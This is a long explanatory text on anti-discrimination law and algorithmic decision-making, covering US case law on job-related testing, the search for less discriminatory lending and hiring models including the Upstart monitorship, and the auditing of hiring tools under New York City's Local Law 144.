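The requirement that a hiring test relate to the job comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had restricted Black employees at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the labour department, where every job paid less than any job in the other departments. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began to require a high school diploma and two general aptitude tests for new jobs in those other departments. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

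The Supreme Court held that the company had to show that these requirements related to the job, even if it meant no harm. The company could not show this, because it had adopted them without studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees hired earlier without meeting them were doing the work well. The tests may have measured general ability accurately, but that did not justify using them because the company had not shown that the jobs required that ability.

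Shortly before its trial, Albemarle Paper, a North Carolina mill, hired an expert to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings. In 1975 the Supreme Court found the study inadequate. Scores correlated with ratings in some jobs but not in others. The instructions to supervisors were so vague that nobody could tell what they were rating. The study also covered experienced white workers, mostly in senior jobs, while the mill gave the tests to younger applicants for junior jobs, many of whom were not white.

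Each of these faults could also occur in a study meant to validate a model. A convincing study would do the following:

1. Start with an analysis of the job and choose a measure of performance from it. Supervisors' ratings need clear criteria and a check for bias.
2. Test the model on people who resemble the applicants and whose records the developer did not use in training.
3. Report how strongly scores are related to performance. Among 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant, but it accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in performance.
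4. Check that the relationship holds for each protected group, where the numbers allow.
5. Justify the cut-off. If people who score 60 do the job well, a cut-off of 80 needs another reason.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, which set technical standards for such studies. Withdrawal would not remove the need for evidence, because the requirement that a practice be job related and consistent with business necessity is in the statute.

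Like Barocas and Selbst, Kim thinks a model built from correlations can meet this requirement too easily. She would ask what a correlation means and whether it is causal. King and Mrkonich, lawyers at a firm that represents employers, share some of this concern. They describe a company that found good programmers tended to visit a particular Japanese comics website. Nobody thinks visiting the site improves a person's code, and the correlation may disappear once a more fashionable site appears. By contrast, a football team that times players over a short sprint tests an ability they need in a match.

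Requiring proof of causation would probably be too strict, because employers rarely have it even for ordinary interviews. But an employer that can't explain a correlation should at least keep checking that it holds for new applicants. If the correlation stops holding, the employer loses its justification for any gap the model causes.

### When a true statistic is still an unlawful reason

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made women pay almost 15% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary. It did so because women live longer on average, which nobody disputed, and therefore draw their pensions for longer.

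In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that requiring women to make higher pension contributions than men broke Title VII. The statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. The court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify penalising a woman whom it did not fit. The employer objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The court replied that insurance always involves subsidies, since healthy people subsidise the unhealthy.

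Under *Manhart*, an employer cannot set employees' pension contributions with a model that uses sex to predict how long they will live, even if that model is more accurate than one that doesn't. Business necessity is no defence to disparate treatment either, although Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require one sex. *Manhart* is much less help to a claimant who complains about a neutral input, such as savings or length of service, because accuracy can help to justify using it.

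#### The dispute over statistical discrimination

Philosophers disagree about whether *Manhart* reflects a deeper moral principle. They use the term statistical discrimination for treating a person differently because of facts about a group they belong to. Defenders of the practice argue that nobody can avoid generalising. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that even tests that seem individual rely on generalisations. A strength test for prison guards predicts how a candidate will perform from how other people with similar results performed. If all prediction works this way, generalising can't be wrong in itself. Refusing to use a good prediction also has drawbacks, since a lender that ignores risk has to charge its safer borrowers more.

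The philosopher Hinsch makes this side's position precise by calling a computational procedure non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups. The lender in the table would pass this test on its refusals, which are right half the time in both groups. Hinsch also holds that distributive justice requires proportionate burdens on individuals and a procedure that fits a just overall distribution of benefits and burdens. A model could therefore be non-discriminatory on this view and still be unjust. Whether a model passes the test also depends on the target, as the hospital's model came close to passing for cost but not for illness.

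One objection is that statistics can fail to treat people as individuals. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to what they have made of their own lives. A lender fails to do this if it refuses a careful borrower because of what the neighbours did, without looking at the borrower's own record, but not if it relies on a borrower's own missed payments.

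Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, objects to some predictions even when they are accurate, because they compound an earlier injustice. Aarhus University's *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) gives the example of women who take more parental leave because others unfairly pressure them to do more of the childcare. An employer that prefers men because women take more leave is using the results of that unfair pressure to justify treating women unjustly again. The hospital's model also compounded an injustice if Black patients cost less because they had been denied care.

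Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that justice applies to predictions themselves as well as to the decisions people make with them. They reject the view that developers should look only at a model's performance and leave the social harms to policymakers.

Hellman's argument is persuasive about the hospital, which could have measured illness instead. It is harder to apply to a lender. Low savings may result from past discrimination, but they may also mean that the applicant can't repay, and defaulting would leave the applicant worse off. The argument gives the lender a good reason to look for other evidence of reliability, such as rent payments, and perhaps to accept a slightly lower profit, but it doesn't show that the lender must make a loan it expects to fail.

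## Looking for a model that discriminates less

Usually, many models can predict default as accurately as the one a lender uses, and they don't all refuse the same people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It weakens a lender's argument that the gap between groups is necessary for its model's accuracy.

Suppose 500 Black and 500 white applicants want loans, and 400 in each group would repay. Two models each judge 900 of the 1,000 correctly:

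| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused who would have repaid | 80 | 40 |
| White applicants refused who would have repaid | 0 | 40 |
| Black applicants accepted who default | 0 | 10 |
| White applicants accepted who default | 20 | 10 |
| Black applicants approved | 320 (64%) | 370 (74%) |
| White applicants approved | 420 (84%) | 370 (74%) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.76 | 1.00 |

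Both models wrongly refuse 80 people and wrongly accept 20, so a lender should earn about the same from either. A lender that uses Model 1 can't say that accuracy required all 80 wrongful refusals to be of Black applicants.

Models differ like this partly because training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records to train on and in what order. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on public data about lending and jobs. Among models trained in the same way on the same data, the gap in selection rates often had a spread of about 20%, while the spread in accuracy was nearly always less than 5%. They trained on samples of 3,000 people, so a large lender's models would probably vary less. Still, a lender that trains only one model is relying on luck. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive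 Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that a model picked at random from the equally good ones may discriminate significantly more than the least discriminatory of them.

There is a limit to what multiplicity can do. If two groups repay at different rates, a model that never made a mistake would approve them at different rates, so at some point accuracy and equal approval must conflict. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates where that point is. Suppose we measure a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it accepts minus the share of defaulters it accepts, so a perfect model scores 1. Suppose also that 800 of 1,000 people in one group would repay, and 700 of 1,000 in the other. The most useful rule that approves both groups equally turns away 100 good borrowers from the first group. It accepts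 1,400 of the 1,500 good borrowers and no defaulters, so it scores 0.93. A more realistic model that accepts 80% of good borrowers and 30% of defaulters scores only 0.50.

The gap is therefore rarely mathematically necessary. But the rule that scores 0.93 requires knowing in advance who will repay, so its existence doesn't prove that the lender could have built a fairer model, and someone has to search for one to find out.

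### Running the search

A search that would persuade a sceptical judge has four steps:

1. Write down what the model is for, how to measure its success, and how much accuracy the organisation would give up for a smaller gap. This has to come first, or the organisation can set the tolerance to exclude whatever turns up.
2. Vary the design. A lender can add rent payments or drop an input that contributes little, and a hospital can predict illness instead of cost. Both can change the training settings or move the cut-off for everyone. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends trying different types of model as well as different versions of one type.
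3. Compare the candidates on records that played no part in training, and check that no other group is worse off.
4. Record every candidate's results and the reason for the final choice, particularly if the organisation turned down a fairer model.

Suppose a lender looks for alternatives to its current model, A, and finds two. AUC is the area under the curve, the measure Gillis used. Here it is how often a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a borrower who repaid.

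| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Black applicants approved, if 50% of white applicants are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.780 | 0.62 | 31% |
| B | 0.779 | 0.74 | 37% |
| C | 0.740 | 0.88 | 44% |

Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, model A ranks 780 correctly and model B ranks 779, but B approves 60 more of every 1,000 Black applicants. The lender would have trouble showing that a difference of one pair in 1,000 is real, let alone that it affects profits, so rejecting B would be very hard to justify.

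C gets 40 fewer pairs right than A, which could mean noticeably more defaults or higher prices for everyone. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three thresholds that financial institutions use. Some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model, others accept one within its margin of error, and others accept one that still beats an earlier version of their model. C fails the first threshold but would pass the third if the lender's previous model had scored 0.735.

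The lender's other practices are also evidence. A specialist interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) asked why a lender that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. C's AUC is 5.1% lower than A's, which is slightly more than either figure, so that argument might not be quite enough.

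### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a real search concerns Upstart, an American company whose model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what price. The model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December, Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

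Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor did not test the effect of these changes.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, estimated race from surnames and addresses. It looked for alternative models if a gap in approvals was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. It preferred this threshold to the four-fifths rule because a developer can adjust an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely, which is harder with most hiring tests. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and the public reports leave out the exact figure. The monitor found no single input that seemed to act as a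 close proxy for race, but its method could not detect proxies that the model formed by combining inputs.

To find alternatives, a computer tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and adjusted the training settings. Under the conditions in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an alternative could not perform meaningfully worse than the current model or fail reasonable technical checks. It also could not create a serious gap for another group, worsen an existing one, or be much less accurate for any group.

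The dispute was over what "meaningfully worse" meant. Upstart judged its models by a confidential measure of error that covered both defaults and early repayments. It divided its records into parts, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until it had tested on every part. Using five parts, the monitor calculated that the average error had a margin of 10 points either way, so a repeat on different records would fall inside that range about 68% of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted any performance within that range when it chose to use the model, so an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher should be good enough.

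The monitor concentrated on two candidates:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so it recommended the method instead. The profit figures assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor doubted because the model seemed to overestimate defaults. Model 2 was also as good as the current model at identifying defaulters.

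In a separate experiment with a simpler model, an alternative had 8.9 points more error than the original on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points more on later loans. This suggests that small differences may not last. However, the monitor had used some of the later records to choose the alternative's inputs, which weakens this evidence.

Upstart rejected the 10-point rule, saying the rule would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Its business depends on lenders and investors who care a lot about accuracy. It preferred to test two models on the same records and look at the difference between them. The parties never agreed, according to the last of the four reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

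Upstart seems to have the better statistical argument. Some batches of loans are hard for any model to predict, and testing both models on the same batch removes that shared noise. A difference of 4.8 points can therefore be real even if each model's score is uncertain by 10. The monitor's rule would also, oddly, require a lender with fewer records to accept a bigger drop in score, because its margin would be wider. The monitor estimated that running 15 tests instead of five would shrink Upstart's margin to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just fall within it.

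But a real difference can still be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main point. The evidence on this is mixed. Upstart normally wanted an improvement of at least one point before it would update a model, so it presumably cared about a 4.8-point difference. The estimated loss of profit, though flawed, is more relevant to the legal question than either side's margin of error.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a ratio falls below 0.90. Because of the cost, it planned to use a newer and supposedly better search method only for ratios below 0.80 or for models that overestimate a protected group's defaults. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not check this. It also proposed cheaper loans for disadvantaged applicants, which the monitor and the two groups decided they could not endorse.

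The monitor warned that a lender that insists on performance exactly equal to the existing model's will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model. The developer has tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. Under such a requirement, Relman Colfax wrote, even an elaborate testing programme may be "window-dressing".

### Improvements that vanish on new data

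A search can also produce a model that only looks fairer. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all have a true adverse impact ratio of 0.62, and tests each on a sample of applicants. Chance typically moves each result up or down by about 0.03. If these errors are unrelated, the best of the 100 will appear to have a ratio of about 0.70, and the lender will report an improvement. On new applicants, that model's ratio will be about 0.62.

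If the models' true ratios also vary by about 0.03, the best measured ratio will be around 0.73 and the chosen model's true ratio around 0.67, so about half of the apparent gain is real. The lender should measure the real gain by testing the chosen model once, at the end, on a separate batch of records not used for training or selection.

Laufer and colleagues tested this kind of search on census data. They retrained a model up to 100 times, chose the version with the smallest gap between groups on one set of records, and measured the gap again on another set. As they trained more versions, the gap on the new records shrank on average, with no loss of usefulness, but they became less likely to have picked the fairest version. A lender can therefore gain from choosing among many models but shouldn't claim to have found the best one.

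Claimants can make the same mistake, and may have more opportunity to, because they search after the lender has used its model. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the lender's old records and everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap on the new, but no lender could use it. They conclude that measured results alone can't settle whether a model counts as an alternative. A court also has to ask whether it can reasonably expect the proposed model to work on future applicants, and should be wary if that model is much more complicated than the one it would replace.

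Later data can show that the model a lender chose has a larger gap than an alternative that looked identical before launch. That justifies switching models, but it is a poor reason to blame the lender for its original choice.

In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) offer a formal test of whether an improvement is real. The analyst uses one part of the data to find a candidate model and the other part to check whether it is both fairer and at least as accurate. A dishonest analyst could split the data in many ways and report only the most favourable result. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 64%. Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeat the split several times and take the median p-value, which must be below 2.5% for a 5% test. They applied the test to the hospital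 data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study and found that the model could be made much fairer without losing accuracy.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a test for data that record outcomes only for people who were selected, as most lenders' data do. It counts a model as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for both groups. That strict definition would probably exclude B over a difference of 0.001.

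Gillis, Meursault and Ustun wrote an optimisation program that can sometimes find the least discriminatory version of a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the program looks for the smallest gap while keeping both kinds of error within limits. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for models in general, finding the exact best one can be impractically hard, but that a lender with full information could efficiently get very close to it. Failing to find the least discriminatory model is therefore a weak excuse for not finding a less discriminatory one.

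### Whether firms have a duty to search

Emily Black and her co-authors argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that firms should have to make reasonable efforts to find less discriminatory models. Multiplicity implies that such a model exists "in nearly all cases", but claimants are badly placed to show this. A firm can search much more easily because it controls the training, though defendants have had little incentive to do so.

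Critics reply that a firm could always train one more model, so the duty has no obvious end. Hays and colleagues propose that the firm decide what a given reduction in the gap is worth, and stop once the expected benefit of another model is no more than the cost of training it. If all the models come from the same random process, the 61st has one chance in 61 of beating all of the first 60. In their experiments, each model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and sometimes fewer than ten models were enough. Training all four million models in the experiments cost about $165 in computing time.

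A bank with millions of records would pay much more for each model. The rule also covers only retraining of the firm's chosen design, so a lender that has retrained 60 times may still need to try better inputs or a different target. But the argument that searching is endless looks weak. A more serious cost is the profit a firm might lose by adopting a less accurate model, and neither courts nor regulators have said how much loss is too much.

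The legal objection to requiring a search is stronger. In the United States the claimant must normally identify the alternative, and Title VII makes an employer liable if it "refuses to adopt" one, which it can hardly do if nobody has shown it the model. A general duty to search would therefore take a new statute or a generous reading of existing ones. European law comes closer to imposing such a duty because it puts the burden of proof about alternatives on the defendant.

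American lenders have looked for less discriminatory models mainly because regulators expected it. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every regulated lender they heard about had a team responsible for fair lending, and a lawyer at one said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Lenders worried more about official examinations than about lawsuits.

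The quality of the searches varied widely. Most lenders removed one input at a time and retrained the model, a method that several of the engineers thought no longer worked on complex models. A few lenders built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best. Others would accept no loss of performance. The business side usually made the final decision, and could turn down a fairer model and accept the legal risk. The sample left out small lenders, and participants may have described their employers' practices too favourably.

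These interviews are mostly about a system that the federal government has since been dismantling. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, a car lender has little federal reason to search for a fairer model, and if it finds one and rejects it, it has created evidence that could be used against it under state law. The case for a duty to search is therefore stronger than in 2024, but federal agencies are much less likely to impose one.

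### Whether the search may take account of race

A lender can't compare racial gaps without using data on race, and many lenders fear that using it is itself disparate treatment. They often withhold the data from the people who build the models. An engineer at one lender told Black and colleagues that builders would be instructed to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another lender limited how many times its builders could run a bias-estimating tool, in case they learned too much about race from the results.

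*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the case that causes the most concern. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was disparate treatment, which an employer could justify only with a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

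The timing therefore matters. A lender that chooses B before it has scored anyone is designing a test. If it scores applicants with A, sees who passed and then switches to B to change the result, it is doing something much closer to what New Haven did.

Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many such choices are not discrimination and so need no special justification. Developers make dozens of decisions when they build a model, and no single correct version exists before they consider fairness. A white applicant whom model A would have approved and model B refuses has not lost anything they were entitled to, because the lender was never obliged to use model A. Kim sees collecting better data or reconsidering the target as ways of removing an unfair obstacle. Models that use an applicant's race to make predictions are harder cases, and Kim thinks some of them are probably unlawful.

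This argument is persuasive for B, which applies the same rule to everyone. It would not protect a lender that gave each race its own cut-off. For hiring tests, Title VII expressly forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. It is less clear whether the law allows methods that use race during training but not afterwards. Upstart planned to use one in which a second model detects disparities and helps to correct the first. Other lenders avoid such methods because they consider them too risky.

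The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 increases the risk, because a rejected white applicant could use the opinion's objection to race-based decisions to challenge a lender that chose B for its ratio. The reasoning in *Ricci* about designing a test still stands. But a car lender, unlike a mortgage lender, can no longer easily argue that federal law required it to look for a less discriminatory model.

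A lender is safest when the change also has an ordinary business reason. If it reaches B by counting rent payments, it learns more about every applicant with a short credit history, and it can defend the new input without mentioning race.

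## Commissioning and reading an audit

An organisation that has tested its model usually wants credit for it, and often asks for that credit by saying that the model "was audited". St George's could have said so about its admissions program. An audit can mean an hour with a spreadsheet or months of work on a company's code, so the claim proves little until someone has answered six questions:

1. Who paid for the audit, and could they have kept it secret?
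2. Who chose the scope? An auditor hired to look for race and sex bias won't report age bias.
3. What could the auditor see?
4. Which version of the model did the auditor test, and on which people?
5. Which measures did the auditor use? A model can have equal selection rates and predict nothing useful.
6. What did the organisation do about bad findings?

### What each kind of tester can see

In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff test the model. They can see almost everything and can fix a problem before the model rejects anyone, but their employer decides what they look for, and outsiders seldom see the results. In a commissioned audit, an outside firm or a group of academics works under a contract that may limit what they examine and publish.

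Other people test without asking permission, as Kline, Rose and Walters did when they sent 83,000 invented applications to large employers. No employer could limit the study's scope or suppress its results. But an employer's reply doesn't show whether a model or a recruiter made the choice, and some tools are hard to test this way because applicants must do something difficult to fake, such as play a game.

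| What the tester has | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the organisation reported what it had to | Whether the figures are right |
| The ability to apply | Whether a different name gets a different reply | Whether a model or a person caused the difference |
| Records of real applicants and their scores | Selection rates for each job and group | How the model would treat other applicants |
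| The ability to run the model | How the score changes when one detail changes | How the developer chose the target and training data |
| Code, training data and access to staff | Whether race is an input, and whether someone can switch off a fairness check | How customers use the scores, unless they share their records |

Companies often refuse the last kind of access because their models are trade secrets. As a compromise, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting auditors run any tests they like through a remote connection, without receiving the model's weights.

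Payment matters because an auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone matters. But organisations normally choose and pay the people who audit their models, just as the factories did.

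### Two commissioned audits

Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring tools, had job applicants play online games and used a model to recommend some applicants to the employer. It tested its own models, and by 2019 it had released its testing software, audit-AI, for anyone to use, according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019).

In 2020 pymetrics paid a team from Northeastern University to check whether it kept its promises about fairness. Pymetrics employees introduced the team to the system, helped with the code and co-wrote the resulting paper. The company also had a chance to fix any problems before publication. The team inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact. It did not examine whether success at the games predicts success at work. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit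 as an example of accountability done well and quotes the verdict that pymetrics "passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations we state". The title of the audit paper refers to "fair algorithms" and leaves out the qualifications.

Another group later obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications from those records, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule and agrees with an earlier analysis by the company's own researchers.

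Analysing each position separately changed the result. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant, even after correcting for testing many positions at once. Without the correction, the figure was 17.6%. The 10.6% received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

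This doesn't refute the Northeastern team, which examined how pymetrics had trained seven models, not what later happened to real applicants. It also doesn't prove that any employer broke the law, because an employer might have been able to justify its model. The figures are incomplete, since about 60% of applicants had not given their race. But anyone who took "passed" to mean that the company's models did not disadvantage Black applicants would have been wrong about roughly one position in ten.

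Records from many employers can also reveal that some people are rejected everywhere they apply, a harm that no single employer's audit could detect. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, the models rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would explain. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in the replies to Kline, Rose and Walters's applications, which went to employers that probably used a variety of screening methods.

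HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA examined HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates and relied heavily on interviews with people who had a stake in them. In January 2021 HireVue announced the result, quoting the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it could not support such a broad claim. The audit covered only one use of HireVue's products and left out facial analysis, which had attracted the most criticism and which the company was dropping.

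In both cases the auditors answered a narrower question than the publicity suggested. The pymetrics audit is still the stronger of the two because the auditors had access to the code and published their methods in enough detail for others to criticise them.

### New York City's Local Law 144

In 2021 New York City passed the world's first law to require bias audits of hiring tools, and it began to enforce the law on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if it meets three conditions:

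- An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer has published a summary of the results, and the date it began to use the tool, on its website.
- The employer has told candidates who live in the city about the tool, and what it assesses, at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

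Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, is employed by the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. There is no list of approved auditors, and the employer or the vendor can choose the auditor.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the ordinary adverse impact ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group who score above the median for everyone tested. In one of the city's examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.447 ÷ 0.543 = 0.82.

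The median can be a poor substitute for an employer's real cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 150 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

#### What the law leaves out

The law doesn't set a score that a tool must reach to pass an audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's answers to common questions, confirms that an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors don't have to test for age or disability bias, check that the tool predicts job performance, or look for a less discriminatory alternative.

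Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They are not allowed to estimate race from names and addresses, so anyone who didn't give their race is left out. If there are too few records for a meaningful audit, they can use "test data", for which the city has set no standards.

An auditor can pool records from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The city's first worked example pools records this way, and the pymetrics models' ratio of 0.90 also came from pooling. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately.

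The definition of a covered tool leaves the biggest gap. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer is covered if it gives a model's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but it can claim not to be covered if it weights all three equally, and a rejected applicant would have no way to check that claim.

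### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports on a search of 391 employers' websites by 155 Cornell University students in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with only 11 employers publishing both.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other 380 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Their sample was limited mostly to employers that hire Cornell graduates.

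Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the researchers found were below 0.80. The number may be this low partly because employers with bad results had reason not to publish them. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 for two groups. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule.

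Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This result is closer to the Cornell study's than it seems. The reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, so a large share of audits can contain a low ratio even when only a small share of all ratios are low. An employer could truthfully quote the share of ratios that are low, and a claimant the share of audits that contain one.

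Missing information makes many of the published ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low a group's selection rate could be if everyone with missing data belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants in the group + applicants with missing data)

Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so the published ratio is 1.00. If another 100 applicants didn't give their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the Black selection rate could be as low as 100 ÷ 300, or 33%, and the ratio as low as 0.67. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.80. Even if the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the others, the figure is 28%.

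Some audits had little connection to any real applicant. One used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seem to include results from the same analyses, so a candidate at one of these companies can't tell how much of the data came from that company. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find a published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

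### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

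A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, although the department said it saw no sign of widespread violations. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and carried out those of the HireVue tools, so stricter enforcement would benefit their employer.

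The department has become more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Most of the department's prominent work has been on prices, fees and subscriptions. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine gave a speech the week before an October City Council hearing on AI, in which he set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The council has ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees. The required contents of an audit do not appear to have changed, and the city does not seem to have announced any fines under Local Law 144 as of early December.

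### Whether testing should earn legal credit

Critics of weak audits call them "audit washing". An employer accused of using a model to excuse discrimination can cite the model's audit instead, and an outside expert's certificate may look even more neutral than a score. If the auditor used pooled data and the wrong cut-off, the audit further disguises any discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it to.

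Defenders of legal credit reply that firms would stop voluntary testing if the results could only hurt them. New York shows that this worry is realistic. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives claimants evidence, while the fine for ignoring the law is at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. A lawyer could reasonably advise that not publishing is cheaper. Wright and colleagues note that no federal safe harbour protects employers that publish their results.

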